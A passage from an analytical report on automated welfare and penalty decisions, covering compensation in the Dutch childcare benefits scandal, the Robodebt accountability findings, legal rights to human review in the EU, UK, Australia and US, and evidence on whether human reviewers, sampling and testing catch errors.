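In September 2026 the state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, warned that the government might miss its target of compensating everyone by the end of 2027. SGH was handling about 300 claims a month but needed to handle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At the slower rate, it would complete about 4,500 further claims by the deadline instead of over 10,000.

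Court orders haven't ended the delays. By the end of 2025, judges had told the recovery organisation 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed the date in 14,083 cases, or 79%. When it misses a deadline, it may have to pay the parent a penalty. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. They can't create trained staff, and the money comes from the public budget rather than from anyone responsible for the delay.

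A family from Nijverdal won a ruling in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully, but three years later was still seeking compensation for its actual losses. An independent examination has found that the affair caused psychological harm to the parents and their children. Their lawyer says this is the first time anyone has established that link in a civil case, according to Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026).

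Some harm is even harder to value in money. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reported that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. The number does not show how many of them would have stayed at home if their parents had kept the benefit.

### Payments to parents who may not have been victims

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the roughly 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. NRC based this on seven people close to the assessments and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If each of these 20,000 parents received at least €30,000, they were paid at least €600 million in total.

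The dispute is about letters that Toeslagen sent to parents whose claims did not match their childcare provider's records. If a parent did not answer the letter or the reminders, Toeslagen could stop the benefit. When the recovery operation began, officials could find copies only of letters sent from 2017 onwards. They decided that if no copy existed and the parent said no letter had come, they would believe the parent and treat the decision to stop the benefit as biased.

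The policy moved the burden of proof from the parents to the government. This was understandable, since Toeslagen had lost documents in the past and wrongly blamed parents for not sending them. But a separate database had recorded which letters went out and which replies came back. Government auditors examined this database and found signs that the process was standardised and the records were consistent.

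Palmen (2026), in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Palmen (Financiën)*, rejected NRC's account as incorrect or incomplete, arguing that the database shows only that Toeslagen sent a standard letter. Some parents had handed in documents at a tax office counter, where staff did not always register them properly. However, she thought it unlikely that replies to the bulk letters had gone missing, and said that on average 87% of parents had answered them.

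Her best argument is that officials' records may omit other grounds for compensation. Once officials had recognised a parent because of an unanswered letter, they did not look for other grounds, so some of the 20,000 may have qualified for another reason, such as all-or-nothing recovery. NRC's figure is an estimate by insiders, and a letter in the database does not by itself show that a parent was wrongly compensated.

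Palmen says that only reassessing every parent could settle the number, and refuses to do so because it would cause delay and distress. But reassessing a random sample of 400 parents would be enough to estimate the share to within about five percentage points. The government could promise beforehand that none of them would lose money, though it would still be asking their families to go through their history again.

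The Dutch government will not reclaim compensation wrongly paid to parents in the benefits scandal, except from people who knew they were not entitled to it or deliberately gave false information. It also has no plan to calculate how much it wrongly paid, and these parents can still claim for further losses, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The government is using the database for objections and court cases. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026) reported that, in one case, a court found that a family that had received almost €700,000 was not a victim "with present knowledge".

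Accounts also differ on who knew of the records. NRC's sources say successive state secretaries knew about them and blocked their use because they feared accusations of mistreating parents again. Palmen says the first concrete sign of the database came in the summer of 2024. She acknowledges that staff had earlier questioned whether so many letters could have gone unsent, and that one warning had mentioned records of letters from a particular period.

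### Paying quickly or paying accurately

A light check gets money to families quickly, but it doesn't reliably identify who was harmed. Using the Dutch light check, officials turned away thousands of parents whom they later recognised as harmed, and thousands of others may have wrongly qualified under the generous rules that followed. Individual assessment should lead to fewer mistakes, but a family that has lost its home can't wait 10 years for an exact calculation.

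Australia largely avoided this problem with its refunds. The government had used an unlawful method, its records showed who had paid, and it refunded the amount each person had paid. Nobody had to prove that they were honest or had suffered. The Dutch government had to decide whether officials had treated each parent unfairly, sometimes more than ten years earlier, and it couldn't do that from payment records alone.

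The large flat payment made mistakes more expensive. A smaller first payment, plus a refund of whatever the parent had repaid, would have cost less when it went to the wrong person and given people with weak claims less reason to apply. The government could give families in serious trouble more help separately, as it did with an emergency procedure that 242 parents used to prevent an eviction or seizure.

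Paying too many people can also delay payments to those with the strongest claims. Officials assessed almost 70,000 parents. Each parent they recognised could then apply for further compensation, which may have lengthened the queue for families with the largest losses. NRC's sources said that wrongly recognising so many parents had delayed help for real victims.

### Consequences for officials and ministers

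The Royal Commission referred five officials and Scott Morrison to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate, saying that it could not impose sanctions and that the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct, according to Curtis's *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. The NACC opened an investigation in April 2025 and published the results in March 2026.

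NACC found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. The finding against Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, concerned the 2015 Cabinet submission, and the finding against Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, concerned the ombudsman's 2017 investigation.

The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal courts can't use key admissions and statements from the NACC's investigation, although these helped the public learn what had happened. Felicity de Somerville, from whose bank account Centrelink had taken $11,500, called the lack of charges "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *Grossly disappointing* (2026).

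The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, a former department secretary. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, it found that Morrison failed to realise that his advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said that this cleared him of misleading Cabinet. But the NACC was deciding whether particular acts were corrupt, and it states in its summary that it was not re-examining the scheme as a whole. Its decision does not rule out that Morrison failed to ask why a legal problem had disappeared from the proposal within two weeks.

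Dutch ministers faced greater political consequences, at least briefly. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next one. Three years later, Janet Ramesar, a victim who became a councillor in The Hague, said that people had filed complaints against officials and "in the end nothing happened", according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

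In Michigan the class action was against the state agency, so the settlement did not hold any official personally responsible for the false accusations. In all three places, the compensation came from public money.

### Consequences for vendors

The companies that helped build MiDAS spent years defending a lawsuit, but they were hard to hold responsible because they argued that the agency controlled the rules. In the Netherlands, the tax authority's own staff had trained its risk model. In Australia, Human Services hired the consulting firm PwC in 2017 to help with Robodebt's operational problems. The NACC examined events around that contract, but the six people referred to the NACC were all officials or politicians.

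England's motorway cameras led to a clearer commercial penalty. National Highways' contract with Verra Mobility required type approval, so when the approval was lost, National Highways could claim a breach without proving what anyone at the company had known. A benefits agency could write a similar condition into a software contract, for example by requiring the supplier to pay if an independent sample of debts contained too many errors. But if the agency had ordered the faulty rule itself, as in Michigan, the supplier could reasonably refuse to pay.

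## Legal rights to a human decision, and whether human review works

Of the four legal systems compared here, only the European Union's starts by prohibiting some automated decisions. Britain allows most of them with safeguards, Australia often treats a computer's output as an official's own decision, and the United States requires notice and a hearing, however the agency reached its decision. All four rely at some stage on a person who can review the case and change the result.

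### The European prohibition and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision to cut someone's benefits or impose a debt clearly has such an effect. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 22 prohibits these automated decisions in principle, so an agency can break the law even if nobody complains.

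There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Benefits agencies would normally rely on the last, and the GDPR's preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose that a law may authorise. The authorising law must contain safeguards. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, people must at least be able to give their side, challenge the decision and get a human to intervene. The agency must also keep the risk of errors low and prevent discrimination.

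A European parliament could therefore authorise automatic debt notices, provided an official reviewed the case when someone objected. That review would not help people who did not object, who were the great majority in Michigan.

In the 2023 case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA said that it only provided information and that its clients made the decisions. But the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that calculating such a score was itself an automated decision if the score played "a determining role" in the lender's decision (Court summary, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). Otherwise only the lender would have had a duty to explain the score, which SCHUFA understood and the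 lender did not.

This ruling may affect risk classification models. Before the ruling, the Dutch data protection authority had held that Article 22 did not cover applications selected by the childcare benefit model, because officials reviewed them afterwards. A parent could now argue that the score alone determined whether the payment was held back. The argument is weaker for any later cut, because officials decided that without knowing the score.

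A second ruling dealt with explanations. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary by the Court of Justice of the EU, explains that the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may help. If a company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

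A Robodebt notice that met this standard would have said that the department had spread the year's wages evenly across 26 fortnights, and that the debt would be smaller if the person had earned the money before claiming benefits. Many recipients could have spotted the mistake from those two facts.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition with limited exceptions and mainly clarified the exception for contracts, which matters little to people on benefits. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states agreed their negotiating position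 in October 2026, but the European Parliament still had to settle its own. Article 22 therefore still applies unchanged.

### The AI Act and systems that follow fixed rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them (*Annex III*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). One reason is that people who receive benefits usually depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities (*Recital 58*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

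A system can be high-risk even if an official makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and passes them to a case handler. The Commission considers this high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The Dutch model closely matches this example. Software that only translates an application is exempt from the high-risk duties.

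But the Act applies only to AI. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that follows fixed rules written entirely by people, as well as very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's. Income averaging is hardly more sophisticated, so a system like Robodebt in Europe would probably fall outside the Act. MiDAS probably would too, although the guidelines count some expert systems that reason from encoded knowledge as AI, and a lawyer could argue that its logic trees qualify.

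The guidelines do not bind the courts, but if judges follow them, an agency could avoid the Act's duties by using a cruder method. The GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated processing of personal data whether or not the software counts as AI.

The duties for high-risk systems include human oversight. The overseers must be able to override the output, and the system's design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed systems, the National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the later date covers access to essential services and notes that a separate grace period can also apply.

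### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the European rule after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions by computer if they tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at TLT, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

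Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health. A fully automated decision about a sickness benefit would usually need either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law that required or authorised the decision. These conditions would not apply to a decision about an ordinary overpayment calculated from wages.

The British rules apply when a decision has "no meaningful human involvement". This is a better test than whether a person handled the case, because an official who approves thousands of names based only on green indicators on a screen would probably fail it. However, ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about what counts as meaningful, and they could use this power either to require a proper check or to accept a quick one.

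A further exemption lets the police withhold the usual safeguards where necessary to avoid harming an investigation or prosecution, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The exemption should matter little for ordinary speeding fines, because British police already check camera images before acting on them.

For a benefits agency, the British and European rules may differ little in practice, because European countries can also authorise automated decisions by law. But a European agency needs a law that permits the automation, and someone in parliament may ask how it will work. A British agency can start without such a law if it has the power to make the underlying decision.

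### Australia and the computer as official

Australian statutes often attribute automated decisions to a person. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each one as that official's own. One advantage for recipients is that they can appeal against it like any other decision.

A legal provision that attributes automated output to an official does not make the output correct. The provision also cannot easily supply judgement where the law requires it, as the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments showed.

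Without such a provision, it may be unclear whether an automated letter is a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter from the Australian Taxation Office saying it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. After he paid, the office told him he still owed interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The third, Duncan Kerr, thought the legal idea of a decision had to reflect how agencies now work.

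The majority's reasoning protects an agency from being bound by a template that an official filled in carelessly. But it disadvantages people who act on official letters, since they can't know what anyone was thinking. It could also create a problem for someone who receives an automated penalty, because an important federal statute on judicial review covers "decisions", and an agency might argue that there is no decision to review. The person might reply that a penalty nobody decided on has no legal force.

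The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments' websites would provide plain explanations, and independent experts could examine the business rules. The Commission also recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted these proposals, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025.

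Australia has already legislated a narrower duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and what kinds of personal information those programs use. This would help journalists and lawyers find schemes like Robodebt, but someone who receives a debt notice is unlikely to have read the privacy policy.

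### Notice and a hearing in the United States

The US Constitution bars the government from taking property without due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that this rule covered welfare payments, and that New York had to offer a hearing before it stopped them. Recipients were entitled to notice of the reasons, a chance to speak and question witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who explained the result. The court was mainly concerned that an eligible person could lose "the very means by which to live" while waiting for the dispute to be settled.

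Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the same court allowed the government to stop disability payments before a hearing. Those payments did not depend on financial need, and the decision rested largely on medical reports, which officials could assess on paper. Courts now weigh three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help
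- the government's interests, including the cost of that safeguard

A case from Arkansas shows how the test might work for an automated cut. Colin Lecher described it in The Verge in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018). Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 the state stopped letting nurses set the hours and instead used software that applied fixed rules to questionnaire answers. Her care fell to 32 hours, a cut of 43%.

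Dobbs needed the care for basic things such as getting out of bed, so her interest was at least as strong as that of the welfare recipients in New York. The risk of error was also substantial, since it later emerged that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy. A notice that listed her answers and the rules applied to them could have exposed the fault. A hearing would have helped only if the official could question the result instead of just running the software again.

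On the other side, Arkansas had a limited budget and could not recover hours of care it had already provided. But printing the inputs on a notice costs very little. The balance seems to favour giving Dobbs an explanation and a hearing before the cut. An Arkansas judge struck down the method in 2018, but because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it.

American due process is more useful than a right to human review alone, because it covers what the person is told and can argue. It is also less predictable, because a court has to weigh the three factors for each kind of decision.

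### When people see an automated recommendation

Human review can catch errors, but the evidence that it does so reliably is weak. Most experiments also concern credit, hiring, medicine or criminal justice, so applying their results to benefit debts takes some guesswork.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the larger experiments, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. They were about as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so having a person make the final choice did not remove the bias.

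In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges deciding on bail saw an algorithm's risk assessment in some cases and not in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 1,900 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The algorithm's recommendations did not make judges any better at predicting which defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and following the algorithm alone would have given worse results than leaving the decision to the judge. This gives some support to keeping a person in charge, though judges spend more effort on each case than a clerk with a queue of debt notices.

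Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. A reviewer may therefore add mistakes if they are worse than the software at the task, and is more likely to help if they know something the software doesn't.

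*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, compared how people responded to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. In three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, people did not follow the algorithm more readily, contrary to what many critics expect. Participants in the second experiment were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from a person or a machine. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made them more alert to discrimination.

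The most encouraging evidence comes from a study of real decisions by child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score when deciding which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff had the caller's account and other records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the case.

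### Time, information and authority to refuse

These results suggest that the reviewer's working conditions matter more than whether there is a reviewer. The Allegheny workers had information that the score did not capture, while the police operators checking records from England's faulty motorway cameras had no comparable information.

Giving reviewers enough time is harder, because agencies often automate to avoid paying for that time. Checking the 7,386 people in one of Revenue NSW's daily reports for only five minutes each would have taken about 616 hours, or a full day's work for 82 people. If an agency discloses that one official reviewed such a list in an afternoon, the public can work out that each person's case got about two seconds.

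Reviewers also need permission to disagree. From 2014 Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz. Staff probably had too little time or confidence to overrule the software, though it may have been right in nearly every case. In Michigan, staff who applied the computer's logic trees also had little room to disagree.

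A measured overturn rate helps show whether review works, but it can mislead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed penalties are wrong. A good reviewer cancels 60 of the wrong penalties and 20 correct ones, so the overturn rate is 8%. A reviewer who cancels 80 at random has the same rate but catches only about eight of the wrong ones. To tell the two reviewers apart, an agency could mix in cases whose correct outcome it already knows. Airports similarly add images of weapons to scans of real bags to test whether screeners notice them.

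### The case for fixed rules

Human discretion can be unfair too, because reviewers may show mercy to some people and not others. Schram, Soss, Fording and Houser (2009) tested this in *Deciding to Discipline* with Florida case managers who could cut welfare payments. The managers read descriptions of invented clients, which varied in details such as the client's apparent race. A previous sanction made managers more likely to recommend a penalty for Black and Latina clients, but not for white ones. The state's records showed a similar pattern for Black clients and mixed results for Latina clients.

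A fixed rule would have treated those clients alike. Anyone can also test a rule by changing one fact and running it again, which is impossible with a caseworker's memory of a conversation. Correcting the rule helps everyone at once, whereas retraining 500 officials may change the habits of only some of them.

The argument is strong when the rule is sound and needs only facts the agency reliably holds. It is weaker when the records reflect people's choices, as with the missed appointments behind Australia's payment suspensions. Equal treatment also does little good when the rule is bad, as with Robodebt's averaging.

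Discretion can also reduce disparities. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) found that following the Allegheny tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The workers' decisions reduced it to nine. In Florida, by contrast, discretion seems to have created a disparity. A sensible compromise is to let reviewers stop or reduce a penalty but not increase one, and to publish how often they do so for different groups. This would limit the damage from a harsh reviewer, though some people might still get more leniency than others.

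### Testing, sampling, pausing and proving

Other safeguards depend less on a reviewer noticing a problem in an individual file. Each would probably have helped with some of the errors in the cases from earlier sections, but not with others.

| Safeguard | Where it would probably have helped | Where it would probably have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Robodebt's averaging | England's motorway cameras, if the test covered only speed |
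| Checking a random sample of outcomes | MiDAS's fraud findings | Errors as rare as those of the English cameras |
| Pausing collection during a dispute | Grant Bauserman, who protested on time but lost his tax refund | Michigan claimants who never saw a notice |
| Making the agency prove the debt | Robodebt and Michigan's averaged wages | Dutch parents who had to repay a whole year's benefit |

Robodebt would have been unusually easy to test. The department could have run the averaging formula on 500 old files in which officials had worked out the debt from payslips, and compared the answers. This might have taken a small team a few weeks. But testing only helps if the standard used is correct. Australia's employment department tested its payment software against its own business rules, which no longer matched the law.

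Sampling continues after launch, when the law or the data may have changed. If 10% of debts are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one wrong debt:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

With an error rate as low as that of the English cameras, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 36% chance of including an error. Sampling therefore suits benefit systems with many mistakes, but rare faults need targeted checks, such as examining every camera activation near a change of speed limit. Reviewers should also check the sampled cases against payslips or with employers, because rerunning the software will produce the same wrong answer.

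Pausing collection stops people from losing money while they dispute a decision, though it doesn't correct the decision itself. For someone on benefits, this means payments have to continue, which is close to what *Goldberg* requires. Some people will dispute a correct decision to gain time, and the agency may never recover what it paid them. That loss seems acceptable if hearings are quick. A two-year wait increases both the agency's losses with a pause and the harm to innocent people without one.

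Requiring the agency to prove the debt is the strongest protection because it covers people who never reply. It also has the clearest drawback, which is that some overpaid people would keep the money because their employers have closed or lost their records. Still, an agency with the power to get payroll records can usually establish the facts more easily than the person it accuses.

A legal duty alone is not enough, since Australian law already imposed one during Robodebt. To make the duty effective, the software would have to be unable to issue a debt without evidence of earnings in each fortnight. An independent auditor could then check a few hundred files a year to see whether they contained that evidence. These measures would not have helped the Dutch parents, whose missing contributions were often easy to prove. They needed a law that kept the repayment in proportion to the mistake.
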